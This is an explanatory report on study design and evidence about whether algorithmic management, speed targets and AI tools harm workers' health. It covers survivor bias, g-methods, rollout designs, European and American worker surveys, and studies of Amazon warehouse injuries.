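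The adjusted figure can only indicate whether the target causes distress in some way other than time pressure, and even that result can be wrong. Workers who feel rushed without a target may be on understaffed shifts, and short staffing can cause distress in other ways, such as through angry customers or missed breaks. Comparing these workers with rushed workers who have a target could make the target look protective.

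Published results often separate direct from indirect effects in this way. *Artificial intelligence-driven work systems and employee burnout* (Fang, Han and Ma, 2026) describes a three-round survey of 416 South Korean professionals. AI adoption had no significant direct association with burnout but had a significant indirect one through job stress. Someone who read only the direct result would conclude that AI made no difference to burnout.

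When the diagram is uncertain, timing can help researchers decide what to adjust for. Pain, health and job type from before the target arrived can't be its consequences, so researchers can usually adjust for them. Adjusting for anything measured afterwards needs more care. Bryson, Kauhanen and Rouvinen (2026), in *AI and Worker Well-Being*, compared the job satisfaction of Finnish employees who used AI and those who did not, adjusting for self-rated health from the same survey. If using AI had changed people's health, the adjustment would have removed part of AI's effect on satisfaction from the estimate. They also made the comparison without any adjustment, so readers can see how much adjusting mattered.

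### When injuries change the exposure

Reverse causation occurs when the outcome, or an early stage of it, changes the exposure, as when a picker slows down because her wrist hurts. If she handles 400 items an hour in January and February, slows to 320 in March and gets a diagnosis in April, comparing April's speeds and injuries would link her injury to slow work.

Wang and Li's data suggest something similar may happen with office AI. They surveyed 313 Chinese employees twice, a month apart. People who used AI more in the first round reported more burnout in the second, after adjustment for earlier burnout. But people with more burnout in the first round also used AI more in the second, perhaps because tired workers look for ways to save effort. This reverse result lost statistical significance under a different analysis, so it is only suggestive.

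The healthy worker survivor effect is a related bias, in which people who are hurt or struggling leave and those who remain look healthier. Suppose 1,000 workers have a speed target. Two hundred are susceptible to injury, perhaps because of an old shoulder problem, and have a 30% risk of injury in a year, while the other 800 have a 5% risk. In the first year there are 60 + 40 = 100 injuries, a rate of 10%. If half of the susceptible workers then leave, there are 30 + 40 = 70 injuries among 900 people in the second year, a rate of 7.8%. The rate has fallen by more than a fifth, although the job is just as dangerous.

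The bias also affects comparisons between sites. Suppose a second site has no target and each group of workers there has half the risk, so the site's rate is 5%. If nobody leaves that site, the ratio between the sites falls from 2.0 in the first year to 1.6 in the second. If all 200 susceptible workers had left the site with the target, both sites would have had a rate of 5%, and the target would have looked harmless.

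In some jobs, health rules force workers out. Norwegian offshore oil workers must renew a medical certificate every two years, and conditions such as obesity and high blood pressure can disqualify them. *Occupational exposures and kidney cancer* explains that because these conditions may also cause kidney cancer, workers at higher risk could end up with less exposure, which might even reverse the association between exposure and cancer. Warehouse workers need no such certificate, but those who keep missing targets because of pain may lose their jobs. The same biases complicate the dispute over whether the speed of work causes injuries at Amazon.

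Many researchers try to correct for the survivor effect by adjusting for how long people have been employed. *Confounding and the healthy worker survivor effect*, a review of research on medical radiation workers, found that only three of 16 studies made this adjustment. All three treated employment as a fixed characteristic, but past exposure can affect how long someone stays in a job, so the adjustment could have made the bias worse.

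#### Lagged exposure

A lag means ignoring the most recent exposure. With a two-month lag, the picker's injury in April would be linked to her February pace of 400 items an hour, before the pain slowed her down. Sudden injuries need no lag, and studies of crashes often use a case-crossover design, which compares the minutes before the crash with other times in the same person's work.

Nobody knows the right lag for most injuries, so researchers should choose one before seeing the results and then report results for several others. The study of car workers ignored the latest 21 years of exposure to cutting fluids because cancer develops slowly. This reduced the survivor effect, but a lag can't correct for workers who left before the period it covers.

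#### G-methods

Ordinary regression can't properly handle pain that both results from past exposure and affects future exposure. Suppose a high target in January causes pain in March, and the pain leads a manager to lower the target in April. If researchers adjust for March's pain, their estimate leaves out part of the harm caused by January's target. If they don't, the workers with a lower target in April will include many who were already hurt, so the lower target will look dangerous.

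G-methods, a family of techniques that the epidemiologist James Robins developed, deal with this by treating each month in turn. One of them gives extra weight to workers who stay, so that they also represent similar workers who left. In the example above, half of the 200 susceptible workers left, so each of the 100 who stayed counts twice. The weighted total is 2 × 30 + 40 = 100 injuries among 1,000 people, which restores the rate of 10%. In a real study, the researchers would use earlier pain reports, age, job and targets to estimate each person's chance of staying, then weight those who stayed by the inverse of that chance. This works only if some susceptible workers stay and they resemble those who left.

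Another technique, the parametric g-formula, simulates the whole cohort. Researchers fit models that predict each month's pain, target and employment from what happened before. They then run the models twice, with everyone's target fixed first at 400 and then at 300, and compare the injuries. *Impact of hypothetical improvements in the psychosocial work environment on sickness absence* used this method to compare absence if everyone had the best working conditions with absence if everyone had the worst, which measures how strongly conditions affect absence. It also compared the best conditions with those the employees really had, which is closer to what an employer would gain by improving them.

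The g-formula depends heavily on its models being right. *Reassessing the Link between Airborne Arsenic Exposure among Anaconda Copper Smelter Workers* describes a useful check: simulating the cohort without changing anything and seeing whether the result matches what happened. A good match makes serious errors less likely but can't rule them out. G-methods also can't correct for unmeasured reasons for leaving, so they will help more in a study where researchers ask workers about pain every month than in one that relies on the company's injury log.

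### How many workers a study needs

Suppose researchers want to detect a rise in injuries from 5.0 to 6.5 per 100 person-years. They usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. With equal groups, an approximate formula is:

Person-years per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (r₁ + r₂) / (r₂ − r₁)²

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. This gives 7.84 × 0.115 / 0.000225, or about 4,000 person-years per group. Eight warehouses with 500 full-time workers each would provide that in a year. If workers stay six months on average, each group would include about 8,000 people.

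The number of person-years needed depends mostly on the size of the effect. Detecting a doubling from 5.0 to 10.0 would take about 470 person-years per group, while detecting a rise from 5.0 to 5.5 would take about 33,000. A study of one warehouse can therefore detect a doubling but will probably miss a 10% increase, which could still hurt thousands of people across a large company.

The formula assumes that each worker's injury is independent of everyone else's. But employers usually give a whole site the same software, and people at one site also share managers, floors and recording habits. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how similar people at the same site are, as the share of all variation in the outcome that lies between sites. To account for this similarity, researchers multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of people at each site. With 500 people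 per site and an ICC of 0.01, the multiplier is 1 + 499 × 0.01, or about 6. The study now needs about 24,000 person-years per group, or 48 warehouses with the target and 48 without.

At an average rate of 5.0, even a correlation of 0.01 means that the sites' true rates have a standard deviation of about 2.2, so many sites would differ from each other by more than the 1.5 points the researchers hope to detect. If these differences persisted, a second year of data from the same sites would reduce the number of sites needed only from 48 per group to about 44. Adding sites or comparing each site with its own past would help more.

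### Learning from rollouts

The simplest rollout study compares injuries before and after a site starts using the software. This comparison is reliable only if nothing else that affects injuries changed, which is rarely true in a warehouse, where hiring, heat and peak season all affect them. Difference-in-differences reduces this problem by subtracting the change in injuries over the same period at sites that don't yet have the software.

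| Sites | Injuries per 100 person-years, before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New target introduced in March | 5.0 | 7.0 | +2.0 |
| New target not yet introduced | 4.5 | 5.5 | +1.0 |

In the before-and-after comparison, the target appears to add two injuries per 100 person-years. But injuries also rose by one at the sites without the target, so the difference-in-differences estimate of its effect is one. The two groups don't need to start at the same rate, because the method compares changes. It also needs fewer sites. If the differences between sites were completely stable, about 15 sites per group, instead of 48, could detect the rise from 5.0 to 6.5 with a year of data before and after the rollout.

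The comparison relies on the assumption that injuries would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the new target, which researchers call parallel trends. They can't test this directly, but they can compare the groups over the year or two before the rollout. If injuries were already rising faster at the March sites, the assumption is doubtful. A jump in injuries just before the start date is also a warning sign, because managers may have begun pushing people to work faster while they prepared for the new system.

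The way the company chose the March sites can also bias the comparison. If a company first installs safety software at sites that have just had an unusually high number of injuries, their injury rates will probably fall anyway, and the software will appear to have caused the drop. Researchers should ask the company which sites it chose and why before they look at the injury data.

One real example is the American federal rule requiring lorry drivers to use electronic devices that record their working hours. In 2015 the government predicted that the rule would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year. According to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*, Scott, Balthrop and Miller found that drivers complied much more with the limits on hours, but that crashes may have increased. Drivers had an incentive to speed to cover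 more miles in the hours they had left. The researchers compared small firms, which the rule affected most, with large ones. This comparison would be invalid if something else, such as a surge in demand for freight, had affected small firms differently at the same time.

#### Staggered rollouts

Many companies install software in waves, for example at 20 sites in February, 20 in May and 20 in August. This gives researchers three tests of the same change. A heatwave in May could mislead someone studying only the May sites, but a separate coincidence is unlikely to follow every wave.

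The August sites are a good comparison for the February sites until August, when they switch too. After that, using the February sites as the comparison for the August sites can mislead if harm builds up over time. Suppose that in the autumn the injury rate rises by 0.5 at the August sites because of their rollout, while accumulating tendon strain raises it by another 1.0 at the February sites. Subtracting the February increase from the August increase gives −0.5, so the target would look protective although it raised injuries at every site. Older statistical models often made such comparisons automatically. Newer ones use only sites that haven't yet switched as comparisons, so they need some sites that switch late or never.

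#### Stepped-wedge trials

A company that plans to install software at all its sites can choose the order by lottery, so that only chance determines which site goes first. This turns a staggered rollout into a stepped-wedge trial, a randomised experiment in which every group starts without the software and eventually gets it.

*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes such a trial at the University of Wisconsin's health system. It tested an AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. Sixty-six doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants were randomly assigned to receive it in one of three waves. The share with high work exhaustion fell from 56% to 35%. Fang and colleagues report that the trial's burnout score, which runs from 1 to 5, fell by an average of 0.44 points (95% confidence interval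 0.25 to 0.62).

In a stepped-wedge trial, more people have the software later than earlier, so anything else that changes over time can look like an effect of the software. Afshar and Baumann therefore adjusted separately for each period. They also tested whether the effect varied over time and found little sign that it did, which supports combining the periods. A fall in burnout among people still waiting for the scribe would have suggested another cause.

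Randomisation doesn't guarantee equal groups in a trial this small. The last wave began with an average burnout score of 2.74, compared with 2.36 and 2.33 in the others. The imbalance probably had little effect on the result, because the analysis allowed for differences between individuals and each person provided data both with and without the scribe. A bigger concern is that everyone knew whether they had the scribe, and people who are pleased to get a new tool may report less burnout for a while.

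Software also complicated the trial. The vendor controlled the scribe and could update it without notice, so the tool in week 15 might have differed from the one in week 2. Afshar and Baumann monitored usage and documentation data over rolling two-week periods and investigated sudden changes. Converting the log data to a standard eight-hour day also introduced errors. The scribe at first appeared to reduce work outside normal hours, but the result was no longer statistically significant after they removed the most extreme 3% of observations. The reduction in time spent writing notes held up in a similar check.

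An ethics committee might reasonably refuse to let researchers assign people to a speed target that could injure them. Using a lottery to set the order of a rollout is easier to defend if the company will introduce the target anyway and the researchers agree in advance on an injury rate that would stop the rollout. Randomising the order in which sites lower an existing target would be better still, because nobody would have to work faster for the study, and a fall in injuries would be evidence that the old target caused harm.

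#### Negative controls

A negative control is an outcome that the suspected bias would affect but the software should not. Suppose recorded wrist injuries rise 40% after a new picking target. If kitchen burns among canteen staff at the same sites also rise 40%, better recordkeeping is a more likely explanation than faster picking. If burns stay level, better recordkeeping becomes a less likely explanation. Researchers can also repeat the analysis as if the rollout had happened a year earlier. An apparent effect at the false date would mean that something is wrong with the comparison.

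The method assumes that the same bias affects both outcomes and that the software doesn't affect the control. Slips in the car park would be a poor control for a picking target, for example, if exhausted workers slip more on the way home, because subtracting the rise in slips would hide real harm. A control can also be too rare to be useful, since a 40% rise on four burns a year is fewer than two extra cases. Using several controls helps, and if they disagree, at least one of them probably doesn't meet the assumptions.

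### What longitudinal studies have found so far

The best longitudinal evidence is about AI that helps people do their work rather than software that manages them. Fang and colleagues reviewed 43 studies published up to March 2026, of which 20 measured burnout or one of its components. Only three were randomised trials, and all three tested tools designed to assist people working in healthcare. The evidence on monitoring and algorithmic control came mostly from surveys that questioned people once.

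The three trials of AI scribes are encouraging but vary in quality. One randomised 160 people to use two scribes in turn, and burnout fell with both. The trial compared participants' burnout only with their own scores at the start, so it can't separate the scribes' effect from other changes over the same months. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* describes a stronger trial, in which 238 doctors received one of two scribes or carried on as usual. Both scribes significantly reduced the doctors' task load. However, when the review pooled the studies of burnout, the range of effects predicted for a new setting included no benefit.

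These results can't be applied to speed targets, because an AI scribe takes over a task doctors dislike and leaves them in charge, whereas a target sets a packer's pace. The main practical obstacle to a trial of targets is randomising software within an ordinary employer's rollout, and these results show that researchers can do that.

Studies that follow ordinary employees have mostly found little effect from using AI. Savolainen, Osma and colleagues (2026), in *Social comparison contributes to work exhaustion*, surveyed 2,109 Finnish workers in autumn 2024 and twice more over the following year. Frequent AI use was not associated with exhaustion, whether they compared different workers or the same worker at different times. Comparing workers with themselves rules out the influence of stable traits, such as a gloomy temperament, but not of things that change along with AI use, such as a promotion.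 About 30% of the sample had dropped out by the third round, and those who left had been slightly more exhausted at the start. The analysis also compared AI use and exhaustion in the same round, so it could not show which came first.

According to Savolainen and colleagues, a 2025 study of German panel data by Giuntella, König and Stella also found no adverse effects on workers' wellbeing or mental health. Bryson and colleagues found no systematic link between AI use and job satisfaction among 5,742 Finnish employees in 2023, and somewhat higher engagement among those who worked with AI. Only 9% of the employees worked with AI, which limits what the survey could detect. The satisfaction result comes from a single survey, but Bryson and colleagues also followed people from a 2018 survey through national registers, which record whether someone changes occupation, becomes unemployed or returns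 to education. People who had feared that technology would replace them were no more likely to make such a change. With registers like these, researchers studying speed targets could see what happened to nearly everyone who left a warehouse.

Wang and Li's finding that AI use predicted later burnout is an exception, but their study was small and short and used a convenience sample. With only two rounds, it is also hard to separate changes within a person from lasting differences between people. All these studies asked about using AI or being exposed to it, so a picker whose scanner sets a target of 400 items an hour might truthfully answer that they never use AI and be counted as unexposed.

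Karolinska Institutet's *ALGOSH* describes a Swedish programme that comes closer to providing what is missing. The programme runs from 2023 to 2029 and studies algorithmic management outside platform work. The researchers plan to develop a standard questionnaire, use it in three sectors and, if the data allow, build a job-exposure matrix. They are also following a Swedish logistics company through repeated surveys and interviews.

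Karolinska Institutet's publication list, updated in June 2026, includes the cross-sectional logistics study by Nilsson and colleagues, but no journal article with longitudinal results. The team has presented findings from the logistics company only at conferences. A study of one company can show how work and health change after the company adopts new software, but it needs a comparison group to show that the software caused the changes. If the company's depots adopt changes on different dates, those still waiting could serve as the comparison group.

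## What surveys of workers have found

Most of the evidence on employees managed by software still comes from one-off surveys. In these surveys, workers who report more algorithmic management also tend to report worse health. Estimates of the size of this difference vary widely, partly because researchers express them on different scales.

### Logistics workers in Sweden

Between February and July 2024, Nilsson and colleagues advertised an online survey to Swedish logistics workers on Facebook and Instagram. Two unions also mentioned it in their newsletters. The final sample was 978 drivers and warehouse workers, of whom 78% were men, 91% had permanent contracts and 74% belonged to a union.

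The 11-item scale measured how far software allocated tasks and shifts, gave instructions, monitored workers, assessed their performance and ended their employment. Scores ran from 0 to 30 for warehouse workers and from 0 to 33 for drivers, who answered an extra question about monitoring of their driving. The researchers split the range of scores into three equal bands, which put 553 people in the "no or low" group, 333 in the moderate group and 84 in the high group.

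The table shows how much more common each problem was than in the "no or low" group, after adjusting for age, gender, country of birth, education, income, company size, time in the job, contract type, hours and union membership.

| Outcome | Share of whole sample | Prevalence ratio, moderate exposure (95% interval) | Prevalence ratio, high exposure (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological distress | 23% | 1.50 (1.13–1.98) | 2.12 (1.49–3.02) |
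| Accident at work | 16% | 1.48 (1.07–2.05) | 1.92 (1.22–3.01) |
| Musculoskeletal pain | 42% | 1.21 (1.02–1.43) | 1.54 (1.23–1.92) |
| Headaches | 18% | 1.15 (0.83–1.59) | 1.68 (1.09–2.58) |
| Disturbed sleep | 29% | 1.25 (0.99–1.56) | 1.30 (0.92–1.82) |

Distress means a score above 13 on the K6. Accidents count if they led to at least one day of sick leave in the past year, and pain and headaches count if they occurred more than once a week. Every ratio is higher in the high group than in the moderate group, as expected if the exposure is harmful. The high group has few people, so its intervals are wide. Distress there could be anywhere from 49% more common to three times as common. The sleep result is compatible with no effect and with an 82% increase.

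High exposure was significantly associated with all five problems, including disturbed sleep, among the 592 drivers, but only with distress and accidents among the 378 warehouse workers. The lack of a significant association with pain in warehouse workers is some evidence against the theory that software harms them mainly by making them repeat movements faster, which should cause pain. But if the same share of workers in each job was highly exposed, only about 33 of the 84 highly exposed people worked in warehouses, too few to rule out a sizeable effect. The exposure score also doesn't measure how fast anyone worked or how much they lifted.

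Some of the association probably reflects who gets these jobs. Of the workers born outside the OECD's mostly rich member countries, 26% were in the high group, compared with 7% of the others. Leaving country of birth out of the adjustment raised the ratio for distress from 2.12 to 2.38. The researchers had little information about the kind of workplace and did not adjust for lifting or night shifts. These could account for part of the remaining association if they are common in workplaces that use a lot of software, such as some parcel depots.

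The recruitment method is a bigger worry. About 16% of the sample had taken sick leave after an accident in the past year, whereas 5% of workers in a Europe-wide survey in 2022 reported any work-related accident or injury. Logistics is more dangerous than most work, but the advertisements may also have attracted people who were hurt or unhappy. That would distort the ratios if it happened more among heavily managed workers. Suppose 20% of workers are distressed whether or not software manages them. If people who are both distressed and heavily managed are twice as likely to answer the advertisement as other workers, 33% of the heavily managed respondents will be distressed, compared with 20% of the rest. The prevalence ratio would be 1.7 even though the software had no effect on distress.

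The survey's grouping of workers could also hide harm. The "no or low" group included anyone who answered "to some extent" to nearly every question, and anyone whose employer monitored them constantly but used no other function. If these workers suffer too, the comparison group is less healthy than a truly unexposed one. Mood is least likely to explain the accident result, because people seldom forget an injury that kept them off work, but biased recruitment could still have inflated it.

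### A random sample of European workers

Müller and colleagues had a much better sample but much cruder questions. They used OSH Pulse, a 2022 telephone survey of 27,242 randomly selected workers in the EU, Norway and Iceland. Interviewers asked three yes-or-no questions about monitoring, automatic allocation and third-party ratings. They also asked about health problems in the past year that work had caused or made worse.

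The results are odds ratios. The odds of a problem are the number of people who have it divided by the number who don't, so if 25 workers in 100 are stressed, the odds are 25 / 75 = 0.33. Each added function multiplied the odds by 1.06 for fatigue and for stress, depression or anxiety, by 1.07 for accidents, by 1.08 for musculoskeletal problems and by 1.11 for headaches or eyestrain. All five intervals exclude 1.0, though the one for accidents (1.01 to 1.13) only just does. A worker with all three functions would have 1.06³ = 1.19 times higher odds of stress than a worker with none, which would raise a 25% risk to about 28%.

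The link with headaches and eyestrain may be the strongest because people whose employers monitor and rate them digitally spend more time looking at screens. Müller and colleagues adjusted for economic sector but not for occupation or screen use.

Monitoring was the only function associated with all five problems, with odds ratios between 1.09 and 1.14. Automatic allocation and third-party ratings were each associated only with musculoskeletal problems and with headaches or eyestrain. Monitoring was not necessarily the most harmful function for every problem, however. The largest odds ratio, 1.17, was between ratings and headaches or eyestrain, and for accidents the intervals for monitoring (1.01 to 1.29) and allocation (0.92 to 1.17) overlap heavily.

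For accidents, the association also varied between countries. It was significant only in Greece, at 1.27 per function (95% interval 1.05 to 1.53), and Sweden, at 1.51 (1.27 to 1.81). With 29 countries, chance alone could easily produce a result like the Greek one, but it is unlikely to produce one as strong as the Swedish one. The Swedish result also fits the accident finding among Swedish logistics workers, but it is unclear why Sweden stands out. Müller and colleagues suggest that national safety rules might explain the differences, but Sweden is not known for lax rules.

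#### What the adjustment may have removed

Müller and colleagues also adjusted for five sources of stress at work: time pressure or overload, lack of autonomy, poor communication, bullying, and violence or verbal abuse from customers. They wanted to know whether algorithmic management adds anything to these familiar hazards. But algorithmic management probably does some of its harm by increasing time pressure and reducing autonomy, so adjusting for these two stressors may have led the study to underestimate the harm.

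In the published figures, the number of functions accounted for about 1% of the variation in stress before any adjustment, which corresponds to an odds ratio of roughly 1.2 per function. After adjustment, the odds ratio was 1.06. Compared with a worker with none of the functions, a worker with all three had about 70% higher odds of stress before adjustment and 19% higher odds after it.

The true effect could lie anywhere between these figures, or outside them. If a speed target causes the time pressure, the adjustment removed real harm from the estimate. If badly run companies both overload their staff and buy monitoring software, time pressure is partly a confounder, and some adjustment was right. A survey that measures everything at once can't distinguish these explanations, but publishing the results with and without the five stressors would still help.

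### Why the two estimates look so different

The biggest reason the Swedish ratio of 2.12 is so much higher than the European ratio of 1.06 is that the Swedish figure compares people with high and low total scores, whereas the European figure is for a single extra function. Nilsson and colleagues also estimated the ratio for each additional point on their scale, which was 1.038 for distress, 1.034 for accidents and 1.020 for musculoskeletal pain. Since each item scored up to three points, cubing these ratios gives the ratio for one item going from absent to fully present.

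| Comparison | Distress or stress | Accidents | Musculoskeletal problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, high exposure against low | 2.12 | 1.92 | 1.54 |
| Sweden, one item from lowest to highest answer | 1.12 | 1.11 | 1.06 |
| Europe, one added function (odds ratio) | 1.06 | 1.07 | 1.08 |

On this basis, the two surveys nearly agree. The rest of the gap in distress could come from the difference in adjustment, because Nilsson and colleagues did not adjust for time pressure or autonomy. If 25% of workers without any of the functions are stressed, the unadjusted European odds ratio of about 1.2 corresponds to a prevalence ratio of 1.14, slightly above the Swedish 1.12.

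The samples and outcomes differ too. The Swedish respondents worked in a single industry where software often directs physical work, and they had chosen to answer an advertisement. The European sample covered all kinds of work, and 62% had a university-level education. The Swedish survey measured distress with a standard scale and a high threshold. The European one combined stress, depression and anxiety in one question and counted only problems that people blamed on work.

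The close match may be partly a coincidence, given how many things differ. It also does not show that either estimate is right, because both would be too high if unhappy workers notice monitoring more.

### The PEROSH review and newer European surveys

Martín and colleagues' review of 39 publications, written for PEROSH, a network of European workplace-health institutes, mostly supports the link with stress. However, 24 of the publications concern platform work, such as ride-hailing or small online tasks, so they provide little evidence about employees with a fixed wage and a supervisor. The other 15 include case studies and a laboratory-style experiment as well as surveys.

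Annarosa Pesole's analysis also uses the 2022 OSH Pulse data, so it can't count as independent support for Müller and colleagues. She found that a one-point rise in an index of algorithmic management was associated with a rise of 0.21 in an index of psychosocial risks. Those risks included time pressure, poor communication and lack of autonomy, which Müller and colleagues later adjusted for. Pesole's result makes it more plausible that this adjustment removed part of the effect, although it can't show whether the algorithmic management or the risks came first.

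The review also contains favourable results. In a survey of 412 people doing small online tasks, those whose platform automatically assigned work and pay reported more autonomy and more meaningful work. Those who felt the system reduced them to a number reported less of both. Among 269 Chinese gig workers, engagement was higher when monitoring involved feedback and dialogue, and lower when it was used only to watch them.

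The Finnish Institute of Occupational Health's *Algorithmic management is becoming more common in the Nordics* (2025) reports that three in four of the more than 6,000 employees in a Nordic union survey had at least one form of algorithmic management at work. Two of the institute's staff argued that the problem was how employers used the technology, not the technology itself. The gig-work studies are consistent with that view, but they measured trust and engagement rather than diagnosed illness or injury.

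*OSH Pulse 2025* (Belli and De Keulenaer, 2025) covers a newer wave of the survey, with 28,220 workers interviewed in 30 European countries in March and April 2025. In the EU, 27% said that digital technology allocated their tasks or hours automatically, down from 30% in 2022, and 25% said it monitored them personally. Nearly half (48%) said it set the speed or pace of their work, and 28% said it increased their workload.

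The apparent fall in automatic allocation is doubtful because the survey's wording changed. In 2022 interviewers asked about "digital devices" and gave examples such as tablets and sensors, while in 2025 they asked about "digital technologies". Iceland's share fell from 30% to 12%, and it is hard to believe that so many employers there stopped using scheduling software in three years. Wording matters in other surveys too. Eurofound's *A new world of work* reported that a computer program monitors the performance of 17% of European workers.

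The 48% figure doesn't measure speed targets either, because a clerk waiting for a slow database could truthfully say that technology determines the pace of work. The survey added a more useful question about whether technology gives automated instructions for completing work, and 26% said yes. The data are now in a research archive, so researchers could repeat the 2022 analysis with this fourth function and check whether Sweden and Greece still stand out for accidents.

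### Workers in the United States

Equitable Growth's *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work* (2024) describes the best national survey of American workers so far. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez of Columbia University designed it, and the polling company YouGov surveyed 1,273 workers from its online panel in July 2024. The survey asked how often employers tracked workers' productivity electronically, which comes closer to measuring speed targets than the European question about monitoring does.

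Among workers whose productivity was tracked "all the time", 46% said they had to work faster than was healthy or safe, compared with 15% of those never tracked. The gap in anxiety was smaller, at 53% and 41%. After adjusting for occupation, industry, employer size, union presence, job tenure and personal characteristics, Hertel-Fernandez found that 9.6% of the constantly tracked workers reported an injury in the past year, compared with 5.2% of those never tracked. This ratio of about 1.8 is close to the Swedish result for accidents. The adjustment did not include having to work too fast, which is a likely step between tracking and injury.

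The injury result is less precise than the sample size suggests. Only about 90 people, or 7% of respondents across all levels of tracking, reported any injury. If the two groups contained 300 workers each, for example, they would have about 29 and 16 injuries, and the 95% interval for the ratio would run from 1.0 to 3.4. The result for serious injuries is even less precise. About 5% of constantly tracked workers had an injury that required time off, compared with less than 1% of those never tracked, but these percentages must represent very few people.

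Among workers who strongly agreed that their employer used monitoring for discipline, 57% said they worked too fast, compared with 14% of those who strongly disagreed. Monitoring meant to protect safety or improve performance was not associated with working too fast or with injuries. If this difference is causal, an employer could reduce the harm by ending automatic penalties while keeping the scanners. But people judge their employer's motives partly by how it treats them, so someone who is rushed or injured may conclude that the monitoring exists to punish them. Comparing sites with different written penalty rules would avoid this problem.

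#### Amazon's warehouses

For *Pain Points* (2023), Gutelius and Pinto of the University of Illinois Chicago surveyed 1,484 Amazon warehouse workers at 451 sites between April and August 2023. They recruited the workers through Facebook advertisements that offered a chance to win a $175 gift card. They put a fake warehouse code in the questionnaire to catch people who had never worked at Amazon, and weighted the answers to match the gender, race and ethnicity of Amazon's workforce. This weighting can't correct the results if workers in pain were more willing to respond.

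Of the workers surveyed, 41% said they had been injured while working at Amazon and 52% said they felt burned out. Both problems were more common among workers who more often felt pressure to work faster.

| How often workers felt pressure to work faster | Ever injured at Amazon | Burned out |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 26% | 15% |
| Rarely | 28% | 23% |
| Sometimes | 38% | 45% |
| Always or most of the time | 53% | 78% |

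Among the Amazon workers surveyed, burnout rose steeply with perceived pressure, but the two questions overlap, since an exhausted person will probably feel more pressure from the same target. Workers reported injuries from their entire time at Amazon but only their current pressure, so a picker who hurt a shoulder in 2021 may feel pressed in 2023 because the injury makes the normal rate hard to reach. The survey also measured perceived pressure, not the target itself, so it can't show how much a lower target would help.

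Some answers were favorable. About 61% said they could meet their rate without risking their safety or health, and 25% said the job had improved their physical health, although 40% said it had harmed it. Asked about the purpose of electronic monitoring, 45% said it was mainly for control or discipline and 36% said mainly for developing skills.

Among people who had worked at Amazon for a year or less, 31.6% said they had been injured, while Amazon reported 6.7 injuries per 100 workers for 2022. Gutelius and Pinto doubt that different definitions of injury explain most of this gap and point to underreporting. The survey gives some support to both explanations. Of the workers who did not report their injury, 53% said it wasn't serious and 25% feared negative consequences. Among all injured workers, 19% filed a compensation claim. If the same share of injured newer workers filed, there would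 be about six claims per 100 newer workers, which is close to the official injury rate. The gap may therefore consist largely of injuries that never reached a formal process, including some that belonged in the injury log as well as bruises that needed no treatment.

### Work with AI assistants

Generative AI, which produces text, code or images on request, usually helps office workers without setting their pace. It can still cause work intensification, meaning more effort or output per hour, if employers respond to faster work by demanding more of it. Suppose an analyst writes four reports in an eight-hour day, and AI cuts the time for each from two hours to 90 minutes. The analyst now finishes in six hours and gains two, unless the manager raises the quota. Six reports would take nine hours.

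*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) uses a representative survey of South Korean workers, 51.8% of whom used generative AI for their jobs. Suh and Oh estimate that it reduced working time by 3.8%, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. The correlation between time saved and extra output was close to zero, because workers seem to have taken most of the gain as leisure during working hours. This is the opposite of intensification, although it may not last once managers notice.

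*Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey of public employees in several countries, found that about 80% of those who used generative AI thought it made them more productive, and about 30% said it had increased what was expected of them. Supervisors were more likely than other staff to report a productivity gain (85% compared with 75%). Supervisors who assume that their staff gained as much as they did may expect too much of them. In South Africa, more than 70% of users said AI had changed the scope of their daily work, compared with about 40% in the other regions.

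Interviews and written answers can show how employers come to expect more of workers. In *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026), a preliminary study of software professionals, one participant described bosses who assigned more work and allowed less time for it because they thought AI made everything faster. Another had taken over data science work after layoffs. Many spent extra time checking and fixing AI output, while others said AI had made their work easier. Because the researchers asked specifically about difficult experiences, the answers can't show how common these problems are.

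How people use the tools matters too. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI* (2025) describes a field study in which programmers rated the workload of their tasks on a standard questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index. They rated workload lower when they used either automatic code suggestions or a chat assistant than when they worked without AI. When they used both on the same task, they rated it about the same as without AI. Switching between tools may cancel the benefit, but programmers may also have turned to both when a task was going badly. Only 120 of the 445 recorded tasks involved AI.

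An experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba avoids that problem because it gave an AI assistant to customer-service agents at random. According to *Generative AI in Action* (2026), agents with the assistant responded faster. But among the best performers, using it meant more time away from each conversation, slower replies in the later stages and more customers who immediately came back for help. The experiment measured service, not health, so it can't show whether the faster agents were more tired at the end of a shift.

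*Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) cites a large field experiment in which AI saved office workers time without detectably changing their mix of tasks. The Finnish and German studies that followed workers over time also found little sign that AI harmed wellbeing. The evidence of harm is therefore much weaker for AI assistants than for software that monitors and directs people, but averages could hide workers whose quotas rose. Future surveys could identify these workers by asking how much work their managers expected before and after AI was introduced, and whether they could refuse extra work.

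## Do speed and robots cause warehouse injuries? The Amazon evidence

Researchers struggle to separate working fast from feeling rushed in survey data. Amazon can do this more easily because it records how many items its workers handle and who gets hurt. Three academics have used injury data from its warehouses to compare sites with and without robots. Several teams at Amazon studied whether faster work leads to more injuries, and they disagreed. Part of that dispute became public in December 2024, when Senator Sanders's committee staff published their report and some of Amazon's internal papers.

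### Fewer severe injuries, more minor ones

Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran studied more than 140 American Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020. Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds* reports that sites with robots had 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones. It links the extra minor injuries to repetitive tasks and higher demands at peak periods. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) includes broken bones and traumatic falls among severe injuries.

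It is plausible that robots cause both differences, because they reduce walking but may increase reaching. The differences also go in opposite directions, which makes some other explanations less likely. For example, if robotic sites simply kept better records, they would probably report more injuries of both kinds.

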